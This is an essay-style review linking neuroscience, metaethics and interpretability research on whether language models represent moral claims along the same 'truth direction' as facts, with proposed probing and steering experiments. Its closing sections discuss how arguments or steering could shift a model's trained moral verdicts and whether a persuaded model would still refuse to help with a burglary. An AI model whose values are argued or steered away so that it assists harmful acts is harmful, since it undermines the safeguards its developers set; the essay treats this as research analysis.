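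Among the 24 moral claims, those that people rated as more factual produced less activity in the theory of mind network (standardised coefficient −0.46), and those rated as more preference-like produced more (0.43). For example, "It is irresponsible for airlines to risk the safety of their passengers" had average ratings of 3.9 as a fact and 3.2 as a preference in the appendix to Theriault and colleagues' paper. It produced less network activity than the claim that professors should not tolerate cheating, which averaged 3.2 and 4.3. There was no such relationship among facts or among preferences.

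The researchers propose that the network responds to surprising information about people. If someone says that drunk driving is wrong, you learn almost nothing about them, because nearly everyone thinks so. You learn more from an unusual moral view. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a simpler explanation, that activity depends on agreement with the claim. Among moral claims, agreement was also strongly related to network activity (−0.77). To separate the two explanations, they suggest scanning a conservative who lives in a liberal city. If they are right, a view that is common in the city but that this person rejects should produce less activity than a rare view this person shares.

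The 2020 analysis also weakens the 2017 explanation. Ratings of how much a statement evoked mental states were related to network activity for preferences but not for moral claims. Theriault and colleagues therefore propose that both involve the same predictive process, with different expectations for each.

Theriault and Young (2018) accept that people often experience moral demands as external to themselves, and suggest that this varies from claim to claim. The ethical items in FLEED are uncontroversial, and people find uncontroversial moral claims the most fact-like, so a factual probe that works on these items might work less well on contested claims.

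### Political beliefs under counterevidence

Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris (2016), in *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, tested whether arguments could change strongly held beliefs. They scanned 40 committed liberals as they read eight political statements, such as "Abortion should be legal", and eight non-political ones, such as "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb". Each participant had already agreed strongly with all 16. After five counterarguments to a statement, participants rated their belief in it again on a 7-point scale. Belief fell by an average of 0.31 points for political statements and 1.28 for non-political ones. Several weeks later, it was still 0.20 and 0.75 points below its original level.

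Challenges to political beliefs produced more activity than challenges to non-political beliefs in the default mode network, a set of regions associated with inward-focused thought and thinking about oneself. Challenges to non-political beliefs produced more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps people abandon learned associations. Participants who changed their minds less showed more activity in the amygdala and part of the insula, which are both involved in emotion (correlations of about 0.35).

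This could be evidence that the political statements express something closer to desires, since most of them say what ought to happen, and Kaplan and colleagues note that the non-political ones may be easier to check against evidence. But the participants may also have known more about politics and had replies ready. Politically informed people were more likely to notice that some of the challenges were false, such as the claim that Russia had nearly twice as many active nuclear weapons as the United States. Howlett and Paulus's distinction also doesn't fit the result well, since their testable claims produced more activity in the posterior parietal cortex, as did Kaplan's political statements.

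The language models in the persuasion experiments mostly changed their moral answers more readily than their factual ones. Humans show the opposite pattern, but Kaplan and colleagues recruited people with strong political convictions. A fairer human comparison would use moral and factual claims that matter equally to the participants.

### Moral choices and other choices

*Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* complicates the idea that the brain treats morality like any other preference. Participants alternated between moral and perceptual choices about identical images. The same mathematical model, in which evidence builds up until one option is chosen, fitted both kinds of choice. But the two kinds of conflict produced different activity patterns, and some areas, including the temporoparietal junction, encoded them in opposite directions.

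*Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* found something similar for choices about whom to save or harm and choices about money. People's brains computed the value of the options according to similar principles in both cases, but represented it in markedly different areas. If moral judgment were just ordinary preference applied to serious subjects, we would expect more overlap. Both results are also a reason for caution about models, because two kinds of judgment can use the same procedure without sharing a representation.

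### Comparing models with brains directly

A few researchers have compared language models' activations with brain activity during moral judgment. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, used scans of people who had read about intentional and accidental wrongs and rated how wrong each act was. For each model, they trained a regression to predict brain activity from the model's activations on the same text. Their measure, the brain score, is the correlation between predicted and actual activity on scenarios not used to train the regression.

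Average scores for three older models (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) ranged from 0.14 to 0.27. Fine-tuning the models on ETHICS, the brain data or both did not significantly raise the scores. Scores for regions involved in moral reasoning and theory of mind were no higher than those for visual regions, which served as the control. Any similarity between the models and the brain was therefore probably not specific to morality. Differences in the length or wording of the scenarios could have produced scores of this size.

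*Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* reports a closer match. The study used representational similarity analysis, which compares a table of how similar each pair of items is in the model with the same kind of table for the brain. This avoids matching individual units to individual voxels. If assault and theft are close together and treason is far from both in each table, the two systems arrange these items similarly. The middle layers of several mid-sized models matched the posterior cingulate cortex best, and the same layers predicted people's ratings of wrongness.

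The preprint describes this as a shared computational basis for moral evaluation, but the method doesn't support a claim that strong. Two systems can both group assault with theft because they represent what the acts involve, without evaluating them morally. The reported match is in how the systems arrange moral categories, so it doesn't show whether either one treats a moral claim as it treats a fact.

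Theriault and colleagues have published their 72 statements and brain data, which would allow a more relevant comparison. A researcher could run the statements through a language model and test whether its activations for moral claims are closer to those for facts or for preferences, and whether the same claims are exceptions in both the model and the brain. The analysis would have to control for whether a statement mentions a person and how many people agree with it. It would still measure K, so the researcher would also need to compare accepted and rejected claims.

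### What the comparison can support

The experiments on people and models have similar designs, but fMRI is far coarser than reading a model's activations. If one group of neurons responded to accepted facts and another to accepted moral claims, and both groups lay in the same voxels, the scanner could show the same increase for both. This would be like finding that one layer of a model is involved in both kinds of judgment, which doesn't show whether the layer represents them along the same direction. Pattern analysis across voxels gives more detail, but still less than a model's activations do. Finding one region for ethical and mathematical belief is therefore much weaker evidence of a shared representation than successful probe transfer.

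Researchers can also steer a model or erase a direction, whereas these scans only record activity. The nearest human equivalent to erasure is brain damage. Harris, Sheth and Cohen describe patients with VMPFC damage who reason well about the likely consequences of their actions but seem unable to feel the difference between good and bad choices. Their knowledge seems disconnected from their motivation. But such an injury destroys a large area with many functions, so it can't show that belief and desire had separate representations beforehand.

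The human findings are compatible with both main views of moral judgment. Non-cognitivists don't deny that people agree with moral claims, so they can accept that agreeing with ethical and mathematical statements produces a common signal. Cognitivists can accept that moral claims engage regions for thinking about minds, because ordinary beliefs about other people do too. What people say about the status of moral claims doesn't settle the question either, because they could be wrong about the mental state they are in when they make one. No one has established whether people represent facts and morals in the same way, so a language model that used one direction for both couldn't be called more or less human in this respect.

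## What shared or separate representations would show about moral judgment

Suppose the experiments had gone as well as anyone could hope. A probe trained only on geography ranks moral claims almost perfectly, and careful controls have ruled out agreement and sentiment as explanations. It would then be tempting to argue as follows:

1. A truth probe detects what a model believes.
2. A truth probe trained on factual statements also works on moral statements.
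3. Therefore the model's moral judgments are beliefs.

Both premises are weaker than they seem. The conclusion is also ambiguous, and even if both premises were true, it would not follow in the sense that matters most to philosophers.

A probe detects belief only if the model uses the direction as a belief and is accurate and coherent about it. When Ying and colleagues steered a model along a direction found by training on all the data together, its factual answers got slightly worse, so a probe can read a direction that the model doesn't rely on. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) calls such directions "belief directions" but acknowledges that it is hard to separate a model's own beliefs from commonly held ones. For morality, unlike simple facts, that difference is a large part of what we want to know.

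The evidence for transfer is good only for short, uncontroversial verdicts, and no one has yet shown that it survives the controls for assent.

The word "belief" in the conclusion has a thin sense and a full one. In the thin sense, a model believes whatever it accepts and reasons from. In the full sense, a belief represents how things are and gets its content from doing so. Non-cognitivists only need to deny that moral judgments are beliefs in the full sense, and a shared truth direction is much better evidence that a model's moral judgments are beliefs in the thin sense than in the full one.

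### Deflationism about truth

The philosopher Paul Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, defends a version of deflationism called minimalism. On this view, everything there is to know about truth follows from statements of one trivial form:

the proposition that p is true if and only if p

The proposition that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white. Horwich thinks that philosophers have wrongly treated "is true" like "is magnetic". In his view, magnetism has an underlying nature that physicists can discover, but truth has none, and the word "true" exists only because it is useful in reasoning. Suppose you trust Oscar's judgment about food but didn't catch his last remark. You can still believe that what he said is true. If someone then tells you that he said eels are good, you can conclude that eels are good.

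*Minimalism and Expressivism* (McDonald, 2012) gives "Everything the president said was true" as another example of what the word "true" is for. If the president said that a bridge had reopened and that torture is wrong, anyone who accepts that sentence has to accept both claims. The word could not be used this way if it applied only to claims like the one about the bridge.

A model that uses the word "true" competently will therefore accept "It is true that stealing is wrong" whenever it accepts "Stealing is wrong", since the longer sentence adds nothing. A direction that marks the statements a model would assert will cover moral statements along with factual ones, even if the moral ones express attitudes. On this view, truth has no deeper nature, so the probe could not have found one in the factual sentences and then detected it in the moral ones.

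Horwich considers what this means for emotivism, the view that moral statements express feelings. Emotivists traditionally said that moral statements can't be true or false, a claim that minimalism rules out. He advises them to reformulate emotivism rather than abandon it. An emotivist could say, very roughly, that "X is good" means what it does because people assert it when, and only when, they want X. It would not mean "I want X", any more than "Ouch" means "I am in pain". There would still be moral propositions and beliefs, and they would obey the usual laws of logic. Horwich does not claim this view is correct, only that minimalism allows it.

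Horwich's version of emotivism is testable. If it described a language model, the model's readiness to call something good should rise and fall with its preference for that thing. Gilg and colleagues' steering of Gemma fits this, since it led the model to morally criticize harmless passages. But the theory holds that a model calls something good "when and only when" it prefers it, so a single act that the model reliably condemned while preferring it would count against the theory.

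Ayer's original emotivism is easier to test, but the choice of sentences matters. Ayer thought that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money, and that the rest expresses disapproval. As the philosopher Mark Schroeder points out, this implies that the accusation is true exactly when "You stole that money" is true. On Ayer's theory, the general claim "Stealing money is wrong" can't be true, because it expresses disapproval without stating any fact. A factual probe that worked on accusations about particular acts wouldn't count against the theory, since it could be detecting whether the theft took place. If the probe also worked on general claims, that would be much harder for Ayer to explain.

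### Why quasi-realists expect a shared direction

Quasi-realists go further than Horwich's emotivist. They try to show that even if moral judgments express attitudes, speakers can justify talking as realists do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how, even if the underlying logic of "Stealing is wrong" were no more than "Stealing: Boo!", speakers could still properly say that Fred believes stealing is wrong, or that stealing would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it.

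The quasi-realist Simon Blackburn distinguishes two routes to this result. The fast track first justifies applying "true" to moral sentences, after which talk of moral facts and beliefs needs little further justification. The slow track explains each kind of sentence separately in terms of attitudes. Allan Gibbard, another expressivist, has a related account, on which judging that an act is the thing to do is something like planning to do it.

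Simpson (2017), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, reports that Blackburn now accepts moral truths, moral propositions that represent moral facts, and moral facts that don't depend on anyone's mind. He also counts moral thoughts as beliefs. When Richard Boyd, a realist, defined moral realism by three theses, Blackburn replied, "I agree to all these claims".

If quasi-realism were true of a language model, we should therefore expect its moral statements to share a direction with its factual ones. A result that two theories predict equally well can't favour either of them:

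odds after the result = odds before × P(result | one theory) / P(result | the other)

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a shared direction is 0.9 if moral judgments are beliefs in the full sense, 0.9 if quasi-realism is right, and 0.3 if Ayer was right. Finding a shared direction would then triple the odds of full belief relative to Ayer's view but leave its odds relative to quasi-realism unchanged.

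Wright (1998), in *Comrades against Quietism*, describes Blackburn as wanting to keep open the idea that the "propositional surface" of moral language masks what is really going on. Wright's own minimalism about truth leaves much less room for that idea. A truth direction shared by moral and factual statements could be part of this surface, reflecting inside the model the grammar that the two kinds of sentences share. Philosophers have had to argue about what lies beneath the surface in people, but researchers can at least trace how a language model reaches a verdict.

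### What explains the judgment

Once expressivists accept minimalism about truth, then about belief, facts and representation, they agree with realists on so much that it becomes hard to say what they still disagree about. James Dreier named this problem "creeping minimalism" in 2004. Simpson sets out Dreier's solution, which is to ask what explains a moral judgment. If Judith believes that knowledge is intrinsically good, a realist will explain what her belief consists in by mentioning goodness and her relation to it, while an expressivist will mention only her attitudes, plans and dispositions.

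Matthew Chrisman objected that this gives the wrong answer for false beliefs. If a certain act of torture is not permissible, Suzy's belief that it is permissible can't consist in a relation to the fact that it is, because there is no such fact. Simpson agrees that Dreier asked too much of the realist. Error theorists also think that moral judgments represent the world, although they deny that there is any wrongness to represent. So Simpson contrasts expressivism with representationalism, the view that we need representation to explain what moral words mean. The two views put the same ingredients in a different order, with each arrow pointing from an explanation to the thing it explains:

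representationalist: "good" means good ← "good" represents things as good ← "good" tracks goodness

expressivist: "good" represents things as good ← "good" means good ← simple sentences with "good" express attitudes

Interpretability research is suited to questions about order, because a model's layers run in sequence and each adds its output to the residual stream. If d is the shared direction, x₀ the token's starting vector and u₁ to u_L what the layers add, then the score of a sentence at layer L splits exactly into contributions:

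d · x = d · x₀ + d · u₁ + d · u₂ + … + d · u_L

A researcher could find which layers, and which components within them, contribute most to the scores of "Paris is in France" and "Stealing is wrong", then trace what information those components use. For the Paris sentence, they would presumably use stored information about cities. If the components behind the moral score mainly used the model's preferences, and changing those preferences changed the moral score but not the factual one, the result would look expressivist. If they used descriptions of the act and stored moral generalisations, and changing the preferences did not affect the moral score, the result would look representationalist.

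No published study appears to have traced a shared truth direction in this way, and the evidence is indirect and mixed. Gilg and colleagues' steering result suggests that preferences can influence moral criticism in Gemma. In OLMo, by contrast, the model's judgments depended largely on moral directions that Reblitz-Richardson derived from differences between moral and neutral text, not from the model's choices.

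The main weakness of this test is that Dreier asks what a judgment consists in, while tracing shows what caused it. Wishful thinking can cause someone to believe it won't rain tomorrow, but this is still a belief about the weather. Expressivists agree that learning facts about an act can cause disapproval of it. Finding preferences upstream of a moral verdict would therefore be suggestive but not decisive. The evidence would be stronger if, across many acts and personas, the model's moral verdicts never changed without a change in its preferences.

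The test also can't look for a component that tracks goodness, the last step in the representationalist's explanation, because no one knows what such a component would look like. Some realists think that moral properties have no causal effects. Simpson points out that a belief can be representational even if nothing exists for it to track. The nineteenth-century astronomer Le Verrier believed in Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist. A model learned about Vulcan from text, as it learned about Paris and about stealing. So we would learn very little from failing to find anything that tracks goodness, and the test has to depend on whether attitudes explain the model's moral judgments.

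Minimalism might also apply to factual language. Horwich explains the meaning of every word, including "France", by how people use it. If representation doesn't explain the meaning of any word, the expressivist's account seems to apply to all language, a worry that Dreier himself later raised. A comparative test partly avoids this problem by measuring whether preferences contribute more to the model's moral verdicts than to its factual ones, without settling whether representation ultimately explains anything.

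Philosophers disagree about how much the distinction between realists and quasi-realists matters. Dreier's *The real and the quasi-real* (2018) suggests that different ways of drawing it are best for different purposes. Streumer's *Quasi-Realism for Realists* (2025) argues that realists who identify moral properties with other kinds of property can make the same moves as quasi-realists, and suggests that the remaining difference is unimportant. Even if Streumer is right, whether preferences drive a model's verdicts matters for predicting its behavior, because preferences and evidence change in different ways.

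### Why separate directions would not show non-cognitivism

The opposite result, in which moral verdicts have directions that factual statements lack, would be just as easy to misread. A non-cognitivist might claim it as support, but the same argument would also support false conclusions.

After removing the directions common to all their data, Ying and colleagues extracted three more that were common to their four non-ethical kinds of statement. They then extracted six that definitional, empirical and fictional statements shared but logical ones did not. Directions that leave out ethics don't show that moral verdicts aren't beliefs, because by the same reasoning, directions that leave out logic would show that judging 99 to be less than 100 isn't a belief. The counts depend partly on how many directions the researchers chose to extract, so they don't measure how far apart the kinds are,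 but they do show that it is normal for one kind of statement to be left out of directions that others share.

Differences in processing don't support non-cognitivism either. Poulis and colleagues' probes for sums became accurate in later layers than their probes for city facts, although "37 + 15 = 52" is uncontroversially true or false. Moral judgments, like sums, may need to be worked out, and they would then have a separate direction in later layers whichever theory of moral judgment is correct.

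Adding statements of taste, such as "Liquorice is delicious", which many people regard as expressing a preference, would be more informative. FLEED contains none. If moral verdicts and statements of taste shared directions that no kind of factual statement had, the result would resemble the brain-imaging finding that moral claims were harder to distinguish from preferences than from facts. Even this would not settle the matter, because some philosophers think that "Liquorice is delicious" states a truth about the speaker's tastes, and they could treat moral statements the same way.

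### Embedding moral sentences

A well-known objection to non-cognitivism suggests a different kind of test. The Frege–Geach problem, named after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach, concerns moral sentences that appear inside longer ones. Consider this argument:

- Stealing is wrong.
- If stealing is wrong, then getting your little brother to steal is wrong.
- So getting your little brother to steal is wrong.

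Someone who asserts the opening line may be expressing disapproval of stealing, but someone who asserts only the conditional is not, and might think stealing is fine. If "stealing is wrong" simply expresses disapproval, it seems to mean different things in the two lines, so the argument should be invalid, but it is clearly valid.

*Minimalism and quasi-realism* argues that such embedded sentences are a problem for expressivists but not for minimalists about truth, so minimalism explains the same facts with fewer difficulties. Expressivists have offered many solutions. Derek Shiller proposes that complex moral attitudes are built by a recipe from parts whose functions we can identify in other settings, and that the complex attitudes may have no particular function of their own.

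We can test the problem experimentally in a language model by checking whether its representations of moral sentences combine with "not", "and", "or" and "if" in the same way as its representations of factual sentences. Results on factual sentences provide a baseline. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". All the probes did better than chance, but on three topics they did notably better with "and" than with "or". Poor results with "or" from a moral probe would therefore show nothing special about morality. The same is true of negation, which reverses a factual probe's scores in the early layers but causes no problems in the middle ones.

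Conditionals need a different design, because the question is whether accepting one sentence changes the model's view of another. Schouten and colleagues provide a template. They gave models a premise, such as a description of a picture showing children playing in water, and a hypothesis, such as that the children are wet. They then compared the probe's output for the hypothesis with and without the premise:

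premise effect = p(hypothesis, given the premise) − p(hypothesis alone)

They repeated this with the premise negated, replaced by an unrelated sentence, or scrambled into random characters. They also moved the premise's activations along the belief direction and checked whether the hypothesis moved along the same direction.

The moral version should use invented acts, so that the model has no existing verdict on the conclusion. The model would read "If plorking is wrong, then paying someone to plork is wrong", either with or without "Plorking is wrong" after it, and the probe would then score "Paying someone to plork is wrong". The factual version could use an invented city, as in "If Staakess is in Marbate, then it has a harbour." Researchers could then push the moral premise along the factual truth direction. If this moved the moral conclusion about as far as the same push on the factual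 premise moves the factual conclusion, the model would be using the same direction for moral and factual inference. That would be better evidence for thin belief than transfer alone, because it would show that the model uses the direction.

Schouten and colleagues found that belief directions play a causal role in this kind of inference in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but that irrelevant context often changed the probe's output. Any result about moral judgments would need the same check with irrelevant premises.

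A further control is to run the experiment on matters of taste, using sentences such as "If glimberries are delicious, then glimberry jam is delicious." English lets us embed sentences about taste as freely as any others, and a model could pass all these tests just by knowing how "if" works. If a model passes as easily on taste as on geography, passing is no evidence that moral judgments are more than attitudes.

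Failure on moral conditionals would be more informative than success. If they failed where conditionals about taste and geography worked, that would suggest the model doesn't treat moral sentences as ordinary claims that can be true or false. Success would rule out only the crude view that "Stealing is wrong" works like "Boo!" inside the model. Someone who accepts Shiller's recipe could also accept a mixed result, since the account predicts that some complex attitudes will have no clear function.

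### Talk inherited from people

A language model learns its moral vocabulary from text in which people call moral claims true, argue about them, and use them in conditionals. People would write this way whether cognitivists or quasi-realists were right about moral judgment. A model that predicts such text well would probably process moral and factual sentences alike in many respects, so a shared direction may reflect how people talk rather than the nature of moral judgment.

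A model trained on thousands of wine reviews would learn which wines critics call magnificent. It would accept "This Burgundy is magnificent" as well as "This Burgundy is from 2015", and it might represent both along one direction. Because it has never tasted wine, its judgment might be a belief about how critics rate the wine, even if the critics were expressing pleasure. Similarly, a model could have moral beliefs even if people's moral judgments are attitudes, so we can't infer the nature of human moral judgment from the model's, or the reverse.

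Yu and colleagues cite earlier research on models whose principles don't match their judgments of particular cases, and on models that adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. A model that mainly represented what various groups of people would say might well do both.

The comparison with wine may fit a base model better than a finished assistant, because developers reward models during post-training for acting on some moral judgments. Those rewards could link the judgments to the model's choices in a way that training on text alone did not.

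Even if a model's moral judgments were full beliefs, both realism and error theory would remain open. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, explains that expressivists think realists and error theorists make the same mistake of assuming that moral sentences aim to describe facts. Horwich argues that debates about realism are generally independent of the theory of truth.

### How far argument could undermine trained values

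Which of these accounts is correct affects which arguments should change a model's moral judgments. An ordinary moral argument, such as the one about the little brother, derives a consequence from something the model already accepts. A debunking argument instead casts doubt on the model's moral judgments by pointing to their origin in training.

If a model represented moral sentences along the factual truth direction and used them in inference, an ordinary moral argument showing that a verdict conflicts with other things the model accepts should change the verdict. Irrelevant context also moves belief directions, so some text without an argument could change moral verdicts too.

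Debunking arguments challenge beliefs rather than tastes, so whether they apply to a model's moral verdicts depends on whether preferences drive those verdicts. Blackburn says that his view needs "no truck with" an independent realm of values to which people respond. If that view fits the model, its training has not failed to track any such values, and the argument gives it no reason to give up its disapproval of cruelty.

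The table shows what to expect in each case. These are predictions, since no one has run the experiments.

| Finding | Ordinary moral argument | Debunking argument |
|---|---|---|
| Moral verdicts share the truth direction, and preferences have little effect on them | Should work about as well as arguments about facts | Could weaken the verdicts |
| Moral verdicts share the truth direction, but preferences drive them | Should work if it appeals to something the model favours or exposes a conflict among its attitudes | Could change how the model talks about morality and leave its choices alone |
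| Moral verdicts have their own directions, and preferences have little effect on them | Should work, as it does in arithmetic | Could weaken the verdicts |
| Moral verdicts have their own directions, and preferences drive them | Should work only by way of existing preferences | Should have little effect |

Whether moral judgments and factual beliefs share directions matters only to a limited extent. A subject can still be open to argument if the model represents it along separate directions. For example, a proof can correct a mistake in arithmetic no matter how late in its processing the model computes sums. Separation would mainly limit side effects, because steering or training that changed the model's general sense of what is true would be less likely to change its moral verdicts too.

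Changing a model's moral judgment may also leave its behaviour unchanged. OLMo's refusals depend much less on the moral directions than its judgments do, so if a user convinced it that theft is permissible, it might still refuse to help with a burglary. Llama's refusals and judgments draw on much the same information, so such an argument would be more likely to change its behaviour.
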